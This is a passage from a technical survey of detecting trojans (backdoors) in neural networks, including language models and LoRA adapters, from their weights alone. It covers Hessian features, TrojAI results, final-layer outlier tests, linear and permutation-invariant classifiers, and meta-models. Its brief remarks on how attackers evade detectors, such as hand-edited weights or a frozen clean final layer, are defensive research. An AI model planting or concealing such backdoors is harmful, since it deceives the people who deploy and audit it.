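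The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, which the detector has to flatten into a matrix before it can calculate singular values. A 64×3×3×3 array can become a 64×27 matrix or a 192×9 one, which have different singular values but the same mean and kurtosis.

### Curvature and the Hessian

Reese and colleagues also list features from the Hessian, which describes how the network's loss (its error on some data) responds to small changes in the weights. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial^2 L/\partial w_i\,\partial w_j$. Its eigenvalues measure curvature, so moving the weights in a direction with a large eigenvalue quickly makes the network worse, while moving them in a flat direction, where the eigenvalue is near zero, has little effect. They suggest that Hessian features could help with deep networks, where simple statistics may miss a trojan spread over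 many layers.

The Hessian is much harder to obtain than a mean or a norm. It has one row and one column for each weight, so for a network with 11 million weights it would have about 120 trillion entries, and researchers usually estimate only a few summaries of it. Calculating the loss also requires running the network on data, so a detector that uses the Hessian isn't strictly analysing the weights alone.

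The evidence is mixed on whether trojans change the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) compares a clean image classifier with one trained on CIFAR-10 after a tenth of the data was poisoned. The trojaned network had a larger top eigenvalue and a larger trace (the sum of the eigenvalues), so its loss curved more sharply. But Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, argue that the Hessian over the weights cannot measure data poisoning. They point to earlier work in which attackers edited the weights by hand and avoided the sharp curvature, with eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller.

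Granziol and Flynn's argument starts from linear regression, where the Hessian is $X^\top X$ and $X$ is the table of training inputs. The labels don't appear in this formula, so giving an image the wrong label doesn't change the Hessian. A small trigger on a small share of the images changes $X$ only slightly. They also trained logistic regression models on handwritten digits, and poisoning barely increased the largest eigenvalue.

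*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) used a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the full Hessian. It trained the network on clean digits, continued training with poisoned ones, and subtracted the old weights from the new to isolate the change that created the trojan. In the Hessian, 127 directions accounted for 90% of the total eigenvalue mass, and the change lay mainly in the flat directions outside them. This makes sense because the attacker wants to preserve the network's behaviour on clean data, and moving along steep directions would damage that behaviour. The finding doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 result, since a network could move in flat directions and still end up somewhere with sharper curvature. But it suggests that measuring curvature on clean data is a poor way to find the trojan itself.

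Granziol and Flynn propose the Hessian over the inputs instead, which describes how the loss responds to changes in the pixels. Suppose the trigger changes $|S|$ pixels by an amount $\alpha$ each and raises the loss on the correct label by $\delta L$. If the first-order effect is negligible and the trigger doesn't overlap with directions that already have large eigenvalues, they expect a new eigenvalue of

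$$\lambda = \frac{2\,\delta L}{\alpha^2 |S|}$$

A small, faint trigger with a big effect should thus produce the largest spike. In the digit experiment, poisoning increased the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian much more than that of the weight Hessian. This fits the one-pixel signatures, which also showed that trojaned networks are unusually sensitive to small details. But computing the input Hessian again requires running the network on inputs.

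### From features to a verdict

A detector can calculate its statistics per layer or per channel. Per-layer extraction gives one mean, one kurtosis and so on for each layer. Per-channel extraction repeats the calculation for each slice of the layer, such as the weights that process the red part of an image. According to Reese and colleagues, per-channel features often capture important differences that are lost in averages over a layer. However, twelve statistics for each of 50 layers make 600 features per layer-wise extraction, or 38,400 if each layer has 64 channels and the statistics are calculated per channel. TrojAI's round 12 supplied 120 networks for training, half of them trojaned, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. With so few networks and so many features, some features will separate trojaned from clean networks by chance.

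The meta-classifier is usually a random forest or a set of boosted trees. Both combine many decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests such as whether the kurtosis of layer 3 is above 5. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the networks and features, then combines the trees' votes. Boosting trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Trees work well with features on very different scales, and they can leave out features that don't help.

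*An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) describes an alternative that needs no trojaned examples, so the defender doesn't have to guess what trojans look like. The method fits a mixture of bell curves to the weights of clean networks and flags a suspect network if its weights are too improbable under that mixture. The clean networks must have the same architecture as the suspect network and be trained on the clean version of the dataset.

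### Results in TrojAI rounds 12 to 18

One TrojAI team, from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), used weight statistics and trees in seven consecutive rounds. Reese and colleagues give these results, with the running time for all the models in a round:

| Round | Task | Running time | Cross-entropy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware, first set | 10 minutes | 0.15 | 0.99 |
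| 13 | Finding objects in images | 34 hours | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning, first set | 10 minutes | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 15 | Language | 50 minutes | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning, second set | 17 minutes | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 17 | Malware, second set | 12 minutes | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malware, third set | 9 minutes | 0.97 | 0.72 |

The AUC was at least 0.95 in five of the seven rounds, across very different kinds of network, and the trojan detector took less than an hour in most rounds. Round 13 took far longer because the team extracted many more features and computed eigenvalues for many layers, and the result was still mediocre. Another trojan detector reached 0.93 in that round, so the object-detection networks contained evidence of their trojans that these weight statistics missed.

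Round 18 had the worst result. Its task was again malware detection, but its networks differed from those in rounds 12 and 17. The round 12 networks had two to seven layers and classified PDF files from 135 measurements, and round 17 used simple feedforward networks for Android apps. Judging by the order of the rounds in NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*, round 18 was the first of two on botnet traffic. It used ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, much deeper networks that read the first 784 bytes of a network session as a 28×28 image.

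The cross-entropy figures vary more than the AUCs. Rounds 15 and 16 have the same AUC, but the cross-entropy in round 16 is more than twice as high. Reese and colleagues attribute such differences to occasional mistakes that the detector makes with great confidence. Suppose a detector scores 50 trojaned and 50 clean networks and gives the correct class a probability of 98% for all but one of them. The exception is a clean network that it gives a 99.9999% probability of being trojaned. That network ranks above all 50 trojaned ones, so 50 of the 2,500 pairs of trojaned and clean networks are in the wrong order, and the AUC falls from 1.00 to 0.98. Its cross-entropy is $-\ln(0.000001) \approx 13.8$, which raises the average from 0.02 to 0.16. In round 18 the cross-entropy was higher than 0.69, the value that results from giving every network a probability of 0.5.

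The choice of features also matters a great deal. In round 12, a team from SRI International used histograms of the weights and eigenvalues, with a classifier that ignored the order of the layers. Its AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.99 for ICSI's method. When SRI instead took its histograms from the gradients of the weights on triggered inputs, the AUC rose to 0.91. In round 13, however, the gradient version scored 0.51, no better than guessing.

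### Why larger networks are harder

Reese and colleagues report that weight statistics detected trojans less accurately as networks grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. They attribute this to the spare capacity of larger networks. A large network has many weights that its main task hardly uses, and a trojan can spread over them in changes too small to stand out, whereas a trojan in a small network requires larger changes to individual weights. A difficult task uses more of the network's capacity and leaves less room to hide a trojan.

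Spreading a trojan over more weights helps hide it because each weight changes by a smaller fraction of its usual size. Suppose a neuron has $n$ inputs, all equal to 1, and the trojan must raise their weighted sum by 1. If it changes all the weights equally, each rises by $1/n$, which is 0.01 with 100 inputs and 0.0001 with 10,000. Weights are typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.1 and 0.01 in these two cases, so the trojan changes each weight by about 10% of its usual size in the narrow layer and 1% in the wide one.

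The evidence for a pure size effect is weaker than this suggests, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge. Larger networks produce more features, so the meta-classifier needs more examples to avoid overfitting, and the fall in accuracy may partly reflect a shortage of examples. Architectures aren't strictly comparable either, and trojans may be easier to see in ResNets than in VGG networks. Size doesn't account for the whole pattern in the table. The question-answering networks of round 15 were fine-tuned language models, yet the AUC was 0.95. Fine-tuned networks that share a starting point have similar weights to begin with, which makes an unusual change easier to spot. (The object detectors in round 13 also started from pretrained models, so a shared starting point isn't always enough.)

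If many weights each shift slightly in the same direction, their sum can reveal a change too small to detect in any one of them. The final layer of a classifier is a good place to try this.

### A heavy row in the final layer

In most classifiers, the earlier layers turn an input into a list of features $z$, and the final layer has one row of weights $W_i$ for each class. The score for class $i$ is $W_i z$, usually plus a constant called the bias. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, argue that a trojan should make the target class's row unusually heavy, meaning that its weights have an unusually large average. For a training example with features $z$, one step of training changes each row by

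$$\Delta W_i = \eta\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,z^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability the network currently gives to class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others. The bracket is positive only for the labelled class. Training on a stop sign therefore adds some of that image's features to the "stop" row and subtracts some from every other row.

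In a clean network, each row gains features only from its own class. Poisoning breaks this pattern because the triggered images come from every class but all carry the target class's label. Apart from the trigger, these images still look like stop signs, yield signs and so on, and much of $z$ is unchanged. The target row therefore gains features from every class. If the features are never negative, these gains raise the row's weights, and their average should exceed that of the other rows.

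To find such a row, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q-test, a test for a single outlier in a small sample. They average the weights in each row, sort the averages and calculate

$$Q = \frac{\text{largest} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest} - \text{smallest}}$$

Row sums give the same $Q$ as averages, because all the rows have the same length. The table shows invented row sums for a clean network with ten classes and for two trojaned versions of it. In both, the trojan raises the sum of the target row by 3.2. For simplicity, the other sums stay the same.

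| Class | Clean | Trojan with target J | Trojan with target A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.9 | −1.9 | **1.3** |
| B | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| C | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| D | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| E | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| F | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| G | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| H | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| I | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| J | 0.9 | **4.1** | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

With J as the target, $Q = (4.1-0.5)/(4.1+1.9) = 0.60$. Fields and colleagues give 0.468 as the threshold for an outlier at 90% confidence among eight classes. The threshold is lower for ten classes, so the test would flag this network. With A as the target, the same increase only brings the row slightly above J, and the test misses the trojan. Something similar happened in one of their own tests, on a network that estimates people's ages. The target row was unusually low before the trojan was added, and the trojan didn't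 raise it enough to stand out.

The argument requires features that can't be negative, such as those from a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It also requires a trigger that works on every class. Kolouri and colleagues' trojans only turned one source class into one target class, so they would add the features of a single class. If every class is the target for some other class, no single row should stand out. The test also can't be used on models with only two classes, such as the PDF malware detectors of round 12, because $Q$ is then always 1.

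Fields and colleagues tested the method on 174 trojaned and 502 clean networks from TrojAI. For coloured polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. They chose this threshold using the same networks they tested it on, so the error rates are probably somewhat optimistic. Triggers that apply an Instagram-style filter to the whole image were harder to detect. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, the paper reports a miss rate of 2% in its text but 16.3% in its table.

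Fields and colleagues also trained 20 clean and 40 trojaned networks on German traffic signs, and $Q$ separated them perfectly. Because the classes in this dataset vary in size, from 210 training images to 2,250, it helps test whether a detector only detects that poisoning has made one class more common, a question that the work on learned queries left open. Neither of the two clean networks they plotted had an outlying row, while the target row stood out in both trojaned ones, whether the target was the rarest class or the most common. Four networks aren't many, but the result suggests that the heavy row doesn't come simply from an excess of examples.

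### Sixty-two indicators and a millisecond

The final-layer signature did much worse on a wider range of attacks. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) retested it on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean image classifiers, after tuning its threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset. It caught 64.08% of the trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 11.43% of the clean ones. For classifiers of handwritten digits, it caught 15% of the trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 45.5% of the clean ones. It also failed on vision transformers, whose final features can be negative.

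Yu and colleagues explain why the average weight isn't always enough. If the trigger changes the features from $f(x)$ to $f(x)+\delta$, the target class $t$ beats another class $j$ by a margin of

$$(w_t - w_j)^\top f(x) + (w_t - w_j)^\top \delta + (b_t - b_j)$$

where $w$ is a class's row of weights and $b$ its bias. Training can increase this margin by making the whole target row larger, by adjusting only the weights that line up with $\delta$, or by raising the bias $b_t$. In one of their ResNet-18 networks, the target row looked ordinary but the target class had the largest bias. Fields and colleagues' test doesn't use the bias, so it would have nothing to find there.

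Their own detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines many properties of the final layer. For each class it calculates 12 quantities, including the mean, variance and norm of the class's row of weights, the bias, and how much the row's direction differs from those of the other rows. It also expresses each quantity in four other ways, such as its distance from the average over all classes, which makes 60 indicators. Two combinations of weight and bias bring the total to 62. The detector averages a selection of these to give each class a score between 0 and 1.

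DFBScanner compares a network's list of class scores with the average list from clean networks, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. With three classes and a clean profile of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), a suspect network with scores of (0.3, 0.3, 0.9) has a similarity of about 0.87. If the similarity is below a threshold, DFBScanner classifies the network as trojaned and identifies the class with the highest score as the target. Because the comparison is with clean networks, it can also detect trojans with a different target for each class, and it detected all 120 of these in the tests.

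Yu and colleagues selected the indicators and thresholds using 160 clean and 864 trojaned networks. On the same 1,410 networks as before, DFBScanner caught 97.17% of the trojaned ones and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per network. Neural Cleanse caught 45.33% and wrongly flagged 13.81%, and would have needed more than 24 hours for one network with 200 classes. DFBScanner's 97.17% and 0.95% come from this smaller set, although the paper's abstract gives them next to a benchmark of over 5,000 trojaned networks. On the main collection of 4,320 trojaned and 382 clean networks, its detection rate was about the same, at 97.22%, but its false-alarm rate was 4.19%.

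These figures apply to a well-prepared defender. The best version of DFBScanner uses separate indicators and a separate threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset, and Yu and colleagues chose these using networks with the same ten types of attack as the main test. The detector may still work well with less preparation. When they used a random half of the attacks to set it up, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90.16% to 88.17%. They also tried it without any labelled networks, by mixing a few trojaned networks into batches of clean ones and looking for those least like the rest. It found 104 of the 108 trojaned networks, with no more than one false alarm in any batch. This method requires many networks for the same task, most of them clean.

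DFBScanner caught 96.8% of the trojaned vision transformers on Tiny-ImageNet, but only 66% of the trojans in a smaller, six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues suggest that the smaller network's multiple fully connected layers at the end dilute the anomaly, and that having only ten classes makes this worse. When they varied the size, colour and position of the trigger patch on the same network, DFBScanner caught only 8 of 32 trojans. It also misses most trojans if the attacker takes the final layer from a clean network and keeps it fixed while training the trojan into the earlier layers.

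## Classifying raw weights, and the problem of neuron order

Researchers choose summaries such as means, norms and singular values in advance, and a plausible choice can work poorly. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from TrojAI's round 11, which used image classifiers. The average weight norms of the clean and trojaned networks overlapped so much that a detector based on them would only be guessing, although one might expect larger norms in a trojaned network because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest did a little better when it received the norm of each weight tensor separately (a tensor is an array of numbers, and each layer's weights are stored in one or more of them). It classified 64% of the networks correctly, so the norms contained some information about trojans,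 though not in the expected form.

Huster and colleagues gave a classifier the weights themselves rather than summaries of them. Ordinary classifiers with no special tuning had already used raw weights to distinguish clean from trojaned networks in *MLDS* (2021), a dataset for weight-space analysis. After training on 800 clean and 800 trojaned networks of each type, most of these classifiers were highly accurate on four of the five types and did poorly on the fifth.

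### A hyperplane between clean and trojaned networks

If a network has only two weights, it can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, with one weight as each coordinate. A detector could then look for a straight line with the clean networks on one side and the trojaned ones on the other. With millions of weights, each network is a point in a space with millions of dimensions, and the line becomes a hyperplane. Logistic regression finds a hyperplane and converts a network's position relative to it into a probability of being trojaned:

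$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(W^\top T+b)}}$$

$T$ is the list of the network's weights, $W$ contains one coefficient for each weight, and $b$ is a constant. Training fits $W$ and $b$ by minimising the cross-entropy on the labelled networks.

With 100 networks and 10 million weights, some hyperplane will almost always separate the training networks perfectly, even if someone assigns the labels at random. What matters is whether it also separates networks that the classifier hasn't seen. Huster and colleagues therefore cut down the number of weights before fitting the final classifier:

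1. Subtract a reference model, if there is one, and normalise. In most TrojAI rounds, the networks of a given architecture all started from the same pretrained model. Subtracting its weights leaves only what later training changed. The detector also divides each tensor by its standard deviation.
2. Choose 25 tensors. The detector fits a logistic regression to each tensor separately, tests it on training networks that it has held back, and keeps the 25 tensors with the highest average AUC.
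3. Choose 1,000 weights. Within those tensors, it scores every weight by how well that weight alone separates the clean and trojaned networks, and keeps the best 1,000.
4. Fit the final logistic regression to the 1,000 weights. A penalty discourages large coefficients, and cross-validation (repeatedly holding out 10% of the training networks) sets its strength.

Subtraction alone moves every point by the same amount, so it can't make the two groups easier to separate. It can help when the detector normalises afterwards, because the detector then compares the pattern of changes in each network rather than their overall size, which may depend on factors such as training length. Without the subtraction, the AUC dropped from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15. The subtraction made no difference in rounds 14 and 16, presumably because those networks started from random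 weights and had no common reference.

Choosing tensors first prevents the largest ones from crowding out the rest. A language model might have 64 numbers in a normalisation layer and 20 million in its word embedding table. Even if the 64 numbers are more informative, the embeddings could fill most of the 1,000 places because there are so many of them.

The score for weight $k$ is $\sigma_k = |\mathrm{AUC}_k - 0.5|$. Suppose a weight is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 in three trojaned networks and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0 in three clean ones. The trojaned network has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, so the AUC is 0.89 and the score is 0.39. A weight that is usually lower in trojaned networks can score just as well. But a weight that trojans raise in some networks and lower in others gets a low score, and a linear classifier couldn't use it anyway.

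Some weights will separate clean from trojaned networks by chance. With ten networks of each kind, there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten have the highest values of a given weight, and two of these separate the groups perfectly. In a network with 10 million weights that have nothing to do with trojans, about 108 would therefore separate the groups perfectly. With 25 networks of each kind, even one such weight would be very unlikely. This fits Huster and colleagues' experience that their method generally needs about 50 training networks.

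The suspect network must also have the same architecture as the training networks, since otherwise the lists of weights don't match up. If only a few tensors differ in size, the method leaves them out. The omitted tensors are often those of the final layer, whose size depends on the number of classes, and the detector then can't use the heavy rows that Fields and colleagues looked for.

### Results in the TrojAI rounds

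Huster and colleagues submitted the same method to six rounds. The last column gives the best AUC that any competing method reached.

| Round | Task | Training networks | AUC | Cross-entropy | Best other AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 121 | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
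| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

These are very good results for such a simple classifier, especially since its competitors generally tailored their methods to each round. But in round 16 its cross-entropy was no better than guessing, so its scores weren't usable as probabilities.

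The linear method failed completely in round 13. Huster and colleagues attribute this to the test networks, which had different triggers and a different distribution from the training networks. A shortage of examples is a less likely cause, because round 15 had about the same number of networks, also divided among three architectures. The detector that reached 0.93 used a form of trigger inversion, which depends less on what earlier trojans looked like. ICSI's detector, which used hand-made weight statistics, scored 0.75 in the same round, so the weights contained some evidence that the linear method missed.

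Many of the classifiers trained for Round 9 did poorly because they had too few networks to learn from. The round combined three language tasks with three architectures, so its 210 training networks included only about 23 for each of the nine combinations. When Huster and colleagues added the networks from the test set, which was three times as large, to the training data and evaluated on the holdout set, every classifier reached at least 0.6 and the average was 0.77. On question answering, the hardest of the three tasks, the detector did better on Electra and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa. They see this as evidence that trojans are hidden in spare capacity, and suggest that developers could make tampering easier to detect by using models no larger than a task needs.

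### Swapping two neurons

Comparing networks weight by weight assumes that a given position in the list of weights has the same role in each network, which is usually false for networks trained from different random initial weights.

Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,2x) + 5\max(0,-x)$$

The first-layer weights are 2 and −1, and the second-layer weights are 3 and 5. Swapping the two neurons swaps the two terms of the sum, which doesn't affect the result. But the list of weights changes from (2, −1, 3, 5) to (−1, 2, 5, 3), and a linear classifier could give the two lists very different scores.

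This is permutation symmetry. It holds for any layer of hidden neurons, as Dordevic (2023), in *Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability*, sets out in matrix form. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights going into and out of the layer, $c$ contains the neurons' biases and $\sigma$ is the activation function, then

$$W_2P^\top\,\sigma(PW_1x+Pc) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+c)$$

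because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately and $P^\top$ undoes the reordering. Two neurons have only two possible orders, but ten have 3,628,800, and each additional layer multiplies the number again.

Suppose a trojan always gives one neuron in a layer of 100 an unusually large incoming weight. If the networks start from random weights, that neuron's position is random too, so any given position has the large weight in only about 1% of trojaned networks. A classifier that relies on fixed positions will therefore detect very little. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights mostly avoid this problem. Each neuron stays in the same position during fine-tuning and probably keeps its function, such as responding to vertical edges.

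### Sorting the weights

Huster and colleagues address this by flattening each tensor into a list and sorting it from lowest to highest. In the example with 100 neurons, the large weight then always comes at or near the end of the list. The table shows what sorting does to the two-neuron network and what information is lost.

| Network | First layer | Second layer | Output for $x=1$ | Output for $x=-1$ |
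|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | 3, 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 2 | 5, 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Connections changed | 2, −1 | 5, 3 | 10 | 3 |
| After sorting, all three | −1, 2 | 3, 5 | | |

Sorting makes the original and the swapped network identical, as it should. But it also makes the third network identical to them, even though that network computes a different function because the neuron with incoming weight 2 now has an outgoing weight of 5. Sorting keeps all the values but discards which neurons they connect. The result is a very fine-grained description of how the weights are distributed, so the linear method with sorting is close to a learned version of the hand-made statistics. Huster and colleagues also tried sorting along different dimensions, using singular vectors, and matching neurons across networks before comparing them. None of these reliably beat plain sorting.

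They tested sorting on networks from a 2022 competition that Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*. The organisers trained 3,000 networks for its detection track, half of them trojaned, and divided them among handwritten digits (MNIST), two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and German traffic signs. Entrants couldn't train any trojaned networks of their own. Huster and colleagues used the 250 labelled networks for each task, repeatedly holding out 10% for testing, and compared the results with round 11 of TrojAI. These are the AUCs:

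| Source | Network | Data | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge | Five-layer convolutional | MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge | ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 2022 challenge | ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2022 challenge | Vision transformer | Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11 | MobileNet | Street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11 | ResNet | Street scenes | 1.0 | 0.80 |
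| Round 11 | Vision transformer | Street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The contrast fits the account of shared starting points. The challenge networks had no common ancestor, so their neurons were in no consistent order and sorting helped. The round 11 networks started from pretrained models that had already lined up their neurons, and sorting threw this information away. In a further experiment, Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks from scratch on pictures of clothing. With sorting, 20 training networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95, while without it the detector did very badly. (Sorting also helped when the trigger in the test networks differed from the one in training.)

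It's less clear how much sorting harms detection in fine-tuned networks. On the round 11 leaderboard, the sorted version scored 0.99 over all three architectures, the same as the unsorted one, and Huster and colleagues don't explain why the separate figures are so much lower. In round 15, sorting reduced the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81, but when they left out the reference subtraction, it made almost no difference (0.90 unsorted and 0.91 sorted). Perhaps sorting mainly destroys information about which weights moved away from their pretrained values.

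Rounds 14 and 16 don't fit the account so well. Their reinforcement-learning networks started from random weights, yet the detector scored 1.00 and 0.89 without sorting, and 1.00 and 0.87 with it. The CIFAR-100 networks in the challenge didn't need sorting either. One possible reason is that a trojan sometimes shifts most of a tensor's weights in the same direction, so most positions carry some of the evidence and the order of the neurons hardly matters.

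Mazeika and colleagues made each trojaned network in the challenge by training a clean one further, although Huster and colleagues describe the challenge networks as starting from random weights. To make the trojans harder to find, Mazeika and colleagues added terms to the loss to keep each trojaned network similar to clean ones. The trojaned networks therefore went through a stage of training that the clean ones did not, and a detector might pick up traces of that stage instead of the trojan. The rules of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) addressed the most obvious version of this problem. They allowed any feature derived from the trained parameters but banned the counters in which some layers record how many batches of data they have processed.

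The winning team reached an AUC of 0.9998 on the challenge's test networks, compared with 0.737 for Neural Cleanse and 0.634 for MNTD. Detectors could therefore learn to recognize these trojaned networks from the right examples, whatever features they relied on.

### Layers that ignore the order

Sorting removes the symmetry before the classifier sees the weights. SRI International's TrojAI team instead designed a neural network whose answer can't depend on the order of the neurons. The design begins with a count of parameters, which Reese and colleagues work through for a function of three inputs. Up to second order, a general function has a constant, three linear coefficients and nine quadratic ones:

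$$f(x) = a + \sum_i b_i x_i + \sum_i\sum_j c_{ij}x_ix_j$$

That makes 13 free parameters. If reordering the inputs must not change the answer, the three $b_i$ have to be equal, since otherwise swapping two inputs would change the linear part. By the same reasoning, the three coefficients on the squares $x_i^2$ must share one value, $c_0$, and the six on the products of different inputs must share another, $c_1$. Only four parameters are left. If $s$ is the sum of the inputs and $q$ is the sum of their squares, the function becomes

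$$f(x) = a + bs + c_0q + c_1(s^2-q)$$

The difference grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the general function has 10,101 parameters and the symmetric one still has four. The symmetric function also takes less computation, because its two sums need only one pass through the inputs instead of going through every pair.

A weight matrix has two orders to ignore, that of its rows and that of its columns. SRI's layers handle both with tensor contractions, which multiply entries together and add up the products over shared indices. One example is

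$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k\sum_l X_{ik}X_{lk}X_{lj}$$

or $Y = XX^\top X$ in matrix notation. Reordering the rows or columns of $X$ reorders those of $Y$ in the same way and changes nothing else. Such a layer is called equivariant. Adding up all the entries of $Y$ then gives a number that doesn't depend on the order at all. The contraction is also related to the spectrum, because the singular values of $Y$ are the cubes of those of $X$. SRI's network places contractions between ordinary trainable layers and stacks several of these blocks, so it can learn spectrum-like features along with others that nobody has thought to define.

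The team could rarely apply this to raw weights, because even ten layers with 1000×1000 weights each were too much for a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. The team tried it only in round 12, whose malware detectors had a few small layers. The AUC was 0.80, better than the 0.67 that SRI got from histograms in the same round but far below the 0.99 of ICSI's statistics and decision trees. In round 11, SRI had to use histograms and scored 0.68, whereas Huster and colleagues' linear method scored 0.99. Reese and colleagues suggest two reasons for SRI's mediocre results. The histograms may leave out too much, and SRI's detector ignored the order of a network's layers, which could help with unfamiliar architectures but discards information that may matter.

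SRI did better in round 13, with an AUC of 0.76, by analysing the suspect model's mistakes instead of its weights. The team gave its symmetric network a table of how often the model mistook objects of one class for another on inputs with triggers. The symmetry is useful here because the numbering of classes, like that of neurons, is arbitrary. Since the method needs example triggers, its AUC doesn't measure how well permutation-invariant networks can analyse weights.

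The number of parameters in these layers doesn't depend on the size of the matrix, so a single trained network can process models of different sizes, which Huster and colleagues' classifier cannot do. Lin, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *TeleLoRA*, used this to repair language models. They trained such a network on eight models to generate LoRA adapters, small low-rank updates to a model's weights, and tested it on 21 others that TrojAI had withheld. After the repair, the triggers still worked 59% of the time.

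### Meta-models and neural functionals

A large enough classifier might learn to handle the symmetry by itself. Langosco, Alex and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from another network's parameters whether it contains a trojan (*Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, 2023). They used about 4,000 clean and trojaned convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The meta-model was more than 99% accurate when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training ones, and had "some success" with other kinds. This is one of the best results for raw weights, but the 4,000 networks were all trained on the same photographs, and there were several times as many of them as TrojAI supplied in any round where Huster and colleagues tested their method.

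Dordevic, whose thesis Langosco co-supervised, describes how a transformer can take a network's weights as input. The researcher puts the weights in one long list and cuts it into chunks, which the transformer processes much as a language model processes words. The transformer also learns a code for each position, which indicates what part of the network a chunk comes from. This design doesn't account for permutation symmetry, but researchers can compensate by adding shuffled copies of the training networks, with the neurons reordered and the label unchanged. Dordevic cites two earlier projects that found such copies crucial for preventing overfitting when a transformer learns to model weights. Making the copies doesn't require training more networks, but they can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

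Dordevic also tried to reduce the need for labelled networks. The transformer first learned to fill in hidden chunks of weights, which requires no labels, and then trained on the target task. The first step helped most when there were few labelled networks, though it made the results worse on one task. The tasks included predicting a network's accuracy, its training settings and which class was missing from its training data. None involved trojans, but a trojan detector with only 50 labelled examples might also benefit.

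Other researchers build the symmetry into neural functionals, which are models that process whole networks. The layers in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) share parameters in a pattern that makes them equivariant to reordering of the hidden neurons. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) achieves the same equivariance with attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate different parts of their input. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) gives an algorithm that constructs an equivariant model for any collection of weight tensors from a description of its symmetries. According to Reese and colleagues, neural functionals extract fairly simple features from a whole network, while SRI's design extracts more complex features from a single matrix. Neural functionals can preserve the connections between layers that sorting destroys.

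Little research in this field has addressed trojans so far. As Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* notes, much of the work is on recovering training settings or test accuracy from small image models, and Langosco and colleagues' detector is an exception. The trojaned classifiers in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* should make comparisons easier.

In 2026, several researchers applied weight classifiers to LoRA adapters, which avoid some of these difficulties. An adapter contains only the change to a base model's weights, so there is no need to subtract a reference model, and adapters for the same base model share its order of neurons. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated five spectral statistics for the update to each of four attention matrices and gave the 20 numbers to a logistic regression.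 The regression classified every test adapter correctly for three families of language model.

*Z-PEFT* (2026) reports that PEFTGuard, a detector that keeps the detailed structure of an adapter's raw weights, takes an input too large for efficient training on many datasets at once. Z-PEFT's own detector uses compact spectral features instead. It calculates them separately for each attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention layer, so that averaging over the whole matrix doesn't hide a trojan's local traces.

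## Topology, attribution and decision boundaries as features

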